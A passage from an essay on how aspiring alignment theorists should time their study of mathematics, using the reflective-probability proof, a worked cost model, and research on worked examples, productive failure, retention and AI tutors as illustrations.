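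She also doesn't need to learn the full Tychonoff theorem, because the sentences of the language can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Given any sequence of assignments, she picks a subsequence along which the probability of sentence 1 converges. From that she picks a further subsequence for sentence 2, and so on. If she then takes the first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on, the probability of every sentence converges along the resulting sequence. This is all the compactness she needs here, and she could learn the argument in an afternoon if she already knows what a subsequence is.

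But she can go wrong by looking up too little. Encyclopedia articles usually state Kakutani's theorem for finite-dimensional spaces, which doesn't cover a language with infinitely many sentences. When MIRI released the draft, one reader noticed this problem and pointed out that Fan and Glicksberg had proved the version the draft needed. Another reader found the exact corollary in a textbook. Someone working alone could copy the finite-dimensional statement into her notes and never notice that it didn't fit.

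Soares had studied the logic in advance, but he had to learn the topology on demand. He wrote his walkthrough during his months of self-study, after going through the draft a second time. He could explain the reflection principle, work out an example like G for any threshold, and describe the map f. At the existence proof, he said he didn't understand Kakutani's theorem, sketched the argument anyway, and added that he was reading up on topology. None of the seven textbooks he read that autumn was on topology, but he had learned enough to understand the problem and identify topology as the subject to study next.

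Close reading also turned up a problem with the draft's three rules for coherence, which involve no topology. The rules are that tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). In the comments under Soares's walkthrough, several readers tried to use these rules to prove that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p", and couldn't. One proposed adding a rule that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

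The rule about contradictions then becomes unnecessary. If q is a contradiction, "q and q" and "q and not q" are both equivalent to q, so P(q) = P(q) + P(q), and P(q) must be 0. The logic needed to find this gap is elementary, but the readers also needed the habit of checking claims that look obvious. A newcomer without that habit could miss the gap on either route.

### Not knowing that a theorem exists

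The draft names Kakutani's theorem, so readers know what to look up. A researcher trying to find the proof for the first time has no such help, because the question "can a language contain its own probability function?" doesn't mention convex sets or fixed points.

Suppose the newcomer asks this question but has never seen a theorem like Kakutani's. If she searches for work on self-reference, she will soon find Tarski's theorem, and may conclude that what she wants is impossible. If she persists, she can work out by hand that G should have probability 1/2, and then solve the pair G and H. She could go on to three sentences and then four, but no finite number of cases would cover the whole language. She might continue for months, making no mistakes, and not realise that she needs a different kind of argument.

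She could also find fixed point theorems and choose the wrong kind. *Fixed Points*, the sequence that Garrabrant began with *Fixed Point Exercises*, contains about 30 exercises in three groups, on topological fixed points, diagonalization and iteration. Logicians use diagonalization to construct G, so it creates the difficulty she needs to remove. Iteration means applying a function repeatedly. Iterating x/2 + 1 takes any starting number towards 2, but iterating the map for G takes 0.3 to 1, then 0, then 1 again, and never settles. The existence proof needs a topological theorem. A learner who had tried an exercise or two from each group would have a fair chance of seeing the difference, which is one reason to take seriously Garrabrant's advice to learn about all three.

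The history of the result suggests that recognizing the right tool matters a great deal but isn't enough. Christiano arrived at a week-long MIRI workshop with the idea of using a fixed point theorem to get consistent self-assigned probabilities. He and the other three then spent the week proving that one version after another wouldn't work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they reached a version that seemed to work. They found the right reflection principle only by working on the problem, but if nobody in the group had thought of fixed points, they might well have gone home with only impossibility results.

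A newcomer might have had the same idea after a few lectures on game theory, without taking a topology course, if she noticed that each sentence's probability has to fit the others, just as each player's strategy has to fit the other players' strategies. To notice this, she would have needed to remember that equilibria always exist in a large class of games, and that a fixed point theorem is the reason. She could have left the proof until later. This is the kind of knowledge Wentworth has in mind when he recommends breadth over depth.

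### What it costs to wait

A simple rule can help a learner compare studying a topic now with waiting until she needs it. The rule is only an illustration, and all the numbers below are invented. Let c be the hours it takes to study the topic in advance, and let p now stand for the chance that she will need it. Let d be the hours it would take to learn on demand, q the chance that she won't recognise the need, and V the hours she loses if she doesn't. Studying ahead is worthwhile if

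c < p[(1 − q)d + qV].

The right-hand side is the average number of hours she spends or loses if she waits. If she needs the topic, she either recognises this and spends d hours on it, or doesn't recognise it and loses V hours.

Suppose a full topology course takes 150 hours, and she could learn the relevant part on demand in 40. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance she will need the topic and, if she does, a 50% chance she won't realize it and will lose 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Waiting would then take an average of 0.1 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 52 hours of her time. This is much less than 150, so she shouldn't take the course for this reason alone.

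But nearly all of those 52 hours come from the risk of not recognising the need. If she spends 10 hours on a survey, perhaps reading Beker's slides and trying a few of Garrabrant's exercises, and this cuts q to 0.1, the average time she spends by waiting falls to 0.1 × (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 13.6 hours. Including the survey, the total is 23.6 hours, less than half of the 52 hours without one.

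Other values of p and V give different answers:

| Chance of need (p) | Hours lost if missed (V) | Wait | Survey, then wait | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 52 | 23.6 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 156 | 50.8 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 468 | 132.4 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 152 | 43.6 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 760 | 178 | 150 |

If V is 1,000 hours, full study beats waiting once p is above about 29%, but it never beats the survey, even if the learner is certain to need the topic. When p is 10%, V would have to exceed 13,640 hours, or several years of work, for full study to beat the survey. Full study does best when the learner will probably need the topic and would lose a great deal by missing it, as in the last row. Logic probably meets both conditions for someone who wants to work on self-reference. Topology is harder to judge, though a learner seems more likely to need it now that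 researchers have also used Kakutani's theorem for reflective oracles.

The advantage of surveys grows with the number of topics. If she has ten topics like the one in the first row, she will need one on average. Full study of all ten takes 1,500 hours, compared with 520 for waiting and 236 for surveying all ten first.

Colleagues can also help her notice the connection. Suppose she describes her problem to three other people, and each of the four has an independent 50% chance of missing the connection. All four then miss it only about 6% of the time, and she loses an average of 10 hours by waiting. Colleagues tend to have read the same books, so the chance that all four miss it is probably higher. Still, a newcomer working alone seems to have more reason to read widely than one in a group like Christiano's.

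The rule assumes someone can estimate p and q. The newcomer can't do this for a theorem she has never heard of, so she would have to rely on a mentor or a reading list. The rule also assumes that after 150 hours of study she will always recognise the need and have nothing left to learn. This overstates what textbooks teach, because their exercises rarely ask readers to work out which chapter they need. She may also forget much of what she studied, as Turner did, although she could forget the survey too. She might never finish 150 hours of study for a 10% chance of needing it, or she might lose heart when she has to interrupt a research problem for 40 hours of study.

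The rule's most important omission is mathematical maturity. A course in topology develops it, which reduces the time she will need for every later topic, but the rule covers one topic at a time and so leaves out this benefit. The omission hardly matters if she already writes proofs comfortably. But if she can't yet follow the closed graph argument, it may matter more than any number in the table, and she has a good reason to work through at least one textbook even if she never needs its theorems.

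## Experiments on study before problems, problems before study, and AI help

Psychologists have some students study a method before trying problems and others try the problems first, then give everyone the same test. Most of the students are children or undergraduates. A newcomer still can't look up how many hours she would lose by missing a theorem, or how much a topology course would improve her proofs.

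### Worked examples and working memory

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) make a well-known case for teaching first. They start from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. It can hold perhaps four to seven new items, and people lose almost all of them within 30 seconds unless they rehearse them. Kirschner and his colleagues conjecture that people can actively work with only two or three at once. These limits don't apply to familiar material, because people can draw on any amount of it from long-term memory.

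A beginner searching for a way to solve (a + b)/c = d for a has to keep in mind the equation, the goal and the moves she has already tried. She may find the answer and still not remember how she got there. A worked example shows her that multiplying by c and then subtracting b gives a = cd − b, so she can concentrate on why each step follows. In experiments in the 1980s, Sweller and Cooper found that algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the equivalent problems. Other researchers have since found the same with many kinds of learners and material.

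The same limits could stop a newcomer who opens the *Definability of Truth* draft unprepared, because the main proof depends on more than two or three ideas that would be new to her. Someone who has taken a topology course can read "compact and convex" as one familiar phrase. This is a reason to learn some of the mathematics first, but she could also put the draft aside for an afternoon and study compactness on its own, as a just-in-time learner would.

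Kirschner and colleagues mostly criticise teaching in which students have to discover the material for themselves. They give particular weight to Klahr and Nigam's 2004 experiment on science learning, in which far more students learned from direct instruction than from discovery. The few who succeeded by discovery were no better at applying their knowledge to other tasks. But a just-in-time learner doesn't have to rediscover probability theory. She reads the same textbook definitions and worked examples as everyone else, but chooses when to read them. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against learning without textbooks than against opening one late.

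The advantage of worked examples also shrinks as learners become more expert, and then reverses. Someone who can already solve an equation gains little from reading every step and learns more by solving problems. The effect depends on how well the learner knows the particular subject, so an olympiad medallist may still need worked examples when she first studies martingales. Kirschner and colleagues add that the way experts work in a field isn't necessarily a good way to learn it. A mathematician who picks up a new technique in the middle of a problem has years of related results in long-term memory that a beginner lacks.

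Learners may misjudge which method suits them. Clark reported in 1982 that when students could choose between versions of a course, less able students who chose the less guided version tended to enjoy it even though they learned less from it. More able students who chose the highly structured version also liked it, but achieved less than they did with less structure. The lazy learner complained that foundations felt like homework, and Turner would have felt adrift without a list, but these feelings are not good evidence of which method taught them more.

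### Trying the problem before the lesson

Other psychologists have tested a different order of teaching, which they call productive failure. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) uses the example of standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Usually a teacher explains the concept and formula, then sets problems. In productive failure, students first try to solve a problem about spread with what they already know, and then the teacher explains the standard method.

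For example, a teacher might ask which of two footballers scores more consistently, one with 3, 5 and 7 goals in three seasons or one with 1, 5 and 9. A student who adds up the differences from the average gets 0 for both players, because the positive and negative differences cancel. Another student subtracts the lowest number from the highest and gets 4 and 8, which seems to work. But this method gives 8 for both 1, 5, 5, 5, 9 and 1, 1, 5, 9, 9, although the second set has more numbers far from the average. When the teacher then squares the differences from the average and takes the mean of the squares, students can see what problem squaring solves.

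In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur published a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer (using knowledge in a new situation) than students who were taught first. That would move an average student to about the 64th percentile of the class. On tests of carrying out procedures (51 comparisons), the difference was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage in understanding tended to be larger when students worked in groups and came up with several solutions, and when the teacher built the lesson on those solutions.

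Kapur developed productive failure, so he has a stake in the result. He and Sinha searched for studies among articles that cited key papers on the method, so they could have missed relevant work that didn't cite those papers. In about half the comparisons, researchers assigned whole classes rather than randomising individual students, and the groups sometimes differed in other ways, such as having different teachers. Adjusting for publication bias raised Sinha and Kapur's estimate from 0.36 to 0.87. Such adjustments usually lower an estimate, and this one relied on the statistically significant results, so 0.36 seems safer.

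Instruction before problems worked slightly better, on average, for children in the second to fifth grades and for general skills, such as designing an experiment that changes one variable at a time. One explanation is that students who try such a task alone get little sign of what they are doing wrong. Research skills are also general, so a failed attempt at research may not teach a newcomer how to do it better.

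In a 2004 experiment, Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin showed why the lesson after the attempt matters. They had some ninth-grade students try to invent a way to compare results on different scales, such as records in two sports. The others learned a method and practised it. In the test that followed, half of each group received a worked example of standardising scores, and everyone later had to solve a new problem that required it. Students who had tried to invent a method and then received the worked example solved the problem about twice as often as students in any other group, including those who had tried to invent a method but received no worked example.

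These experiments conflict less with the case for worked examples than the two camps' arguments suggest. In productive failure, a teacher still explains the right method, usually within hours or days. Some later research suggests that trying problems first helps less as the material becomes more complex, as we would expect given the limits of working memory. A newcomer could therefore spend an hour trying to bound the probability of a rare failure before reading the relevant chapter on probability. She should probably not attempt the whole *Definability of Truth* proof first.

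A learner who tries a problem first also needs a chapter that explains it afterward. The MATS participants who got stuck on the Hessian tried and failed but didn't get the lesson that should have followed. Someone working on an unsolved problem may wait years for an explanation. A textbook also can't respond to a learner's particular mistake as a teacher can.

A university course provides weaker evidence for trying problems first. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), an ETH Zurich article, about 60% of students on the course did optional exercises of this kind before the lectures. Their pass rate was 20% higher than the historical average of 55%. Students who do optional work would probably pass more often anyway, so the exercises may explain only part of the difference.

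### Skycak's argument for prerequisites

Justin Skycak wrote *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education* and works for a company that sells online mathematics courses. Skycak, in *The Importance of Learning Your Prerequisites*, rests his case on mastery learning, in which students have to show that they can do the prerequisites before they move on. He cites a famous 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, "The 2 Sigma Problem", as evidence that this works very well even in a class of 30. (The two standard deviations in the title refer to students who also had personal tutors.)

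In *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, Skycak advises people to choose their subjects by working backwards from a goal. He says that someone who wants to learn machine learning needs calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics but can skip abstract algebra and number theory. But he objects to choosing individual lessons this way, because a person who doesn't know calculus can't tell which parts of it they are missing.

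That is a good reason to use a well-ordered course once a newcomer knows which subject to learn. But the mastery learning experiments compare ways of teaching a fixed syllabus, and none compares a course with starting on a research problem. Mastery learning also depends on somebody knowing the prerequisites. A newcomer interested in debate can find an ordered course in complexity theory, but nobody can write a course that ends with the right definition of an agent.

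One reader wrote to Skycak that they had dropped out of high school, taught themselves programming, and begun machine learning with a practical course. When they wanted to understand how the models worked, they went back to algebra and then studied calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics. Skycak thought this sounded like a stage of building interest followed by a stage of serious study. He predicts that most people who start from the advanced material give up. This reader didn't, but people who had given up would have been less likely to write to him.

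### What people still know years later

Most of these experiments test students within days, but a theorist may need a subject years after she studied it. Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall (1991) tested people on algebra and plane geometry, some of them decades after high school. West (1991) reports in *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* that they tested 1,726 people, from students to senior citizens. Bahrick and Hall compared the scores with questionnaires and student records.

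People who had taken college mathematics at or above the level of calculus had lost very little of their algebra after half a century, even if they hadn't practised it since. Kitchen Table Math's *Remembering math forever* (2013) quotes the finding that people who had done equally well in the high-school course but took no college mathematics saw their scores fall to near chance over the same period. Grades and aptitude scores predicted how much people knew but had little to do with how fast they forgot it. Bahrick told West that he would spread the same teaching over more years and teach algebra and geometry side by side.

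Bahrick said this couldn't have been a controlled experiment, because nobody can control what people do for decades. Those who took calculus may have liked mathematics more or thought about it more often. But *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* (American Educator, 2015), by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, describes a similar pattern at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers gave final-year students an exam very similar to one they had taken in first-year mechanics. Biology majors had lost about 55% of their ability to solve the problems. Physics majors had lost none, although their understanding of the concepts had declined by 25%.

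Willingham attributes the algebra result to calculus making students use algebra repeatedly for several years. A reading list provides similar practice only if its later books use material from the earlier ones. Soares's logic books overlapped a good deal, but a book on differential equations gives little practice in logic. A just-in-time learner uses each topic at least once, but once may not be enough if she then changes problems. On this evidence, returning to a subject repeatedly probably matters more than whether a learner first learned it from a plan or a problem.

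Instructors can also build in the repetition. *Spaced Retrieval Practice Increases College Students' Short- and Long-Term Retention* (Hopkins, Lyle and colleagues, 2016) compared two schedules in a precalculus course for engineers: practice questions on a topic spread over time, and similar questions bunched together. According to The Learning Scientists' *Spaced Retrieval Practice Benefits Long-Term Learning and Transfer*, students learned more from the spread-out questions, and the advantage lasted into their calculus course the next semester. This supports Turner's use of flashcards, at least for facts and standard methods. A 1999 meta-analysis by Donovan and Radosevich found that the benefit of spacing fell sharply as tasks became more conceptually difficult, so a theorist may need other practice to stay good at inventing proofs.

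People may also overestimate how much they have forgotten. Willingham describes a study in which former missionaries who had once learned Japanese or Korean relearned forgotten words much faster than they learned made-up ones. Turner judged that he had forgotten 95% of what he had read, but he might have relearned it faster than a beginner could learn it. That would be some benefit from the original study, but saving 20 hours of relearning would not by itself justify spending 150 hours on topology.

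Willingham also reports that people forget less on recognition tests. In a review of earlier experiments, scores fell by an average of 16% on tests such as multiple choice, and by 28% when people had to recall the answer. But a theorist who needs Kakutani's theorem has to think of it without a list of options, so these results give little support to Wentworth's hope that a first exposure to a tool will be enough to notice later when it would help.

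### Learning with an AI assistant

A newcomer who gets stuck on Kakutani's theorem can now ask an AI assistant to explain it, starting from whatever she already knows. Learning on demand could therefore take much less time and effort, but she could also get through the proof with the assistant's help and still be unable to do any of it herself. To find out which happens, researchers have to test what learners can do without the assistant.

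In 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey, and they published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. After a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised and then took an exam without help. One group practised with its usual books and notes, another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with an AI tutor that gave hints and withheld answers. Both AI systems used GPT-4. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as the group without AI.

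The students with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores without learning detectably more. Similarly, a newcomer who finishes a difficult calculation with an AI assistant may not have learned to do it herself. She can check by trying a similar calculation the next day without the assistant.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to just-in-time learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50% and those without it 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those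 who had it write most of the code, but they weren't randomly assigned to use it that way.

That experiment suggests that people learn less on demand when they can delegate the step that would have taught them something. This may be a bigger problem for theorists than for programmers, because a programmer who delegates the code at least has a program that runs, while a theorist may not be able to tell whether a delegated proof is correct. The experiment doesn't show that a course would have worked better, since everyone in it was learning on demand.

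In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with 155 university students who were learning to write proofs in a discrete mathematics course. They randomly assigned students to get access to a tutoring system after either the first or the second midterm exam. The system included a chatbot based on GPT-4o and a separate tool that commented on a proof only after the student had written a draft.

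Students with early access scored 2.7 points higher on homework but 2.3 points lower on the second midterm. The exam difference could have been chance, since the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 5.4 points to a gain of about 0.7. A large benefit is unlikely given that interval. Students in both groups could also use other resources outside exams, possibly including other chatbots, which might have hidden some of the effect.

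Between the second and third midterms, when everyone had access, students who used the chatbot more did worse on the next exam, by about 3 points for each extra 100 messages, even after the researchers took earlier scores into account. Use of the proof-review tool showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues warn that struggling students may have asked the chatbot for more help. In a sample of 80 conversations, the chatbot always withheld answers as instructed, so any harm probably didn't come from students copying solutions.

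A larger trial had a better result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 applied classes with 7,200 students, in subjects including probability, optimisation and machine learning. The instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulations. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term. On exams without AI, students in the classes that used the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations relative to those in the waiting classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

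Bastani and one of her co-authors on the Turkish experiment also worked on this one, so the different results don't come from rival groups of researchers. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. Most of the instructors also required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. But the trial was too small to show which tools worked. An instructor who spends weeks redesigning a course may also improve it in other ways, and a newcomer who studies alone has no instructor to redesign a course for her.

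A newcomer might still try to copy the better designs. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a small test in which developers compared their own assistant, designed for learning, with two alternatives. It beat a plain assistant by 0.56 standard deviations on immediate gains and a model told to act as a teacher by 0.34, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. She can ask any assistant to act as a teacher and comment on her drafts without finishing them, but she will have to resist asking for the answer when she gets stuck.

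### Baez's experience with Claude

In March 2026 the mathematician John Baez wrote on a forum for category theorists that he had been learning mathematics with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. In *AI for mathematical research*, Baez (2026) says he found it very useful for reviewing half-understood parts of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other subjects. He checked its claims, asked it to explain unfamiliar terms and often asked for references so that he could read those instead. In numerical work, he noticed mistakes about 15% of the time. He disclosed that someone at Anthropic had paid for his first month; a former collaborator then bought him a year's subscription.

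Once Baez just asked Claude to tell him something exciting, and it described the three-distance theorem. If someone marks the first few multiples of an irrational number around a circle of circumference 1, the gaps between neighbouring marks have at most three different lengths. With the first four multiples of √2, the gaps are about 0.17, 0.24 and 0.41, and the longest is the sum of the other two. Baez checked the theorem on an example from music theory. A newcomer could do the same with a calculator, but she wouldn't learn from the check why the theorem is true.

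Others in the discussion were less impressed. Martti Karvonen had been working with Claude on polynomials in several variables, in arithmetic modulo 3, when it produced a result that was too good to be true. He objected, and it replied that polynomials of degree 3 or more don't exist there because of Fermat's little theorem. The theorem does imply that x³ always equals x modulo 3, so one can replace x³ with x. But x²y also has degree 3, and the theorem can't be used to simplify it. Someone who knew the theorem only by name could easily have accepted the explanation.

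Karvonen caught the mistake because he already knew results that contradicted it. Another participant, a programmer, said that using these systems well takes critical judgement, and worried about how young people starting now would develop it. This is an argument for learning to write proofs before relying on an assistant, though it rests on a few experts' experience. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are much older than the model Baez used, which is itself no longer the newest. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes like the one Karvonen found, but they can also do more of a student's exercises for her, so the harm in the Turkish experiment could get worse.

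An assistant may help most with recognition. In the same discussion, Alex Kreitzberg said that even the free models seemed extremely good at finding the right terminology for a vague definition. A newcomer who describes her problem about self-assigned probabilities might get the term "fixed point theorem" within a minute.

The rule for deciding whether to wait shows how much this could matter. In the topology example, waiting used an average of 52 hours. If an assistant halves the time it takes to learn the topic on demand, from 40 hours to 20, the average falls only to 51. If it cuts the chance of missing the need from 50% to 20%, the average falls to about 23 hours, almost the same as with a 10-hour survey first. These numbers are invented, and none of the trials above measured whether AI helps people notice which mathematics a problem needs.

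### From classroom experiments to research

Medical schools have tried something like learning on demand for years at a time. In problem-based learning, which McMaster University introduced in 1969, groups of students try to diagnose patients' symptoms and look up the science as they go. Kirschner and colleagues describe a 1993 review by Albanese and Mitchell, which found that these students did worse on basic science exams and studied more hours a day. They got better ratings for clinical work but ordered more unnecessary tests. Another review that year found no difference in problem-solving ability. Later, a supporter of the method suggested giving students direct instruction once a problem has made them need it.

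This comparison resembles the choice in alignment more closely than an algebra lesson does, and it doesn't clearly support starting with problems. But students couldn't always avoid either method's weaknesses, and their teachers knew what a doctor has to know. An alignment theorist may never discover that they missed a theorem, while a group of medical students that misses a piece of physiology will come across it again in an exam or a patient.

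Most experiments are much shorter than a medical degree. In one trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 125 medical students reviewed orthopaedics for a week. In another, mathematics classes in Sierra Leone used an AI tool in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Even the 19-university trial measured learning over single terms. A student who gains 0.36 standard deviations from trying a problem before one lesson might gain more by doing so before a hundred, or the benefit might fade once the method becomes routine.

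The limits of working memory and the benefits of returning to a subject over several years should apply to a 25-year-old theorist as much as to a schoolchild. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over, because the tests used questions with known answers. Participants didn't have to make a vague problem precise or decide whether it was worth solving.

The experimenters also limited how long students could struggle before someone explained the method. A newcomer working alone could spend six months on an attempt and learn no more than she would have in two hours. Classroom experiments can't easily test Skycak's prediction about people giving up, because students usually have to stay until the lesson ends.
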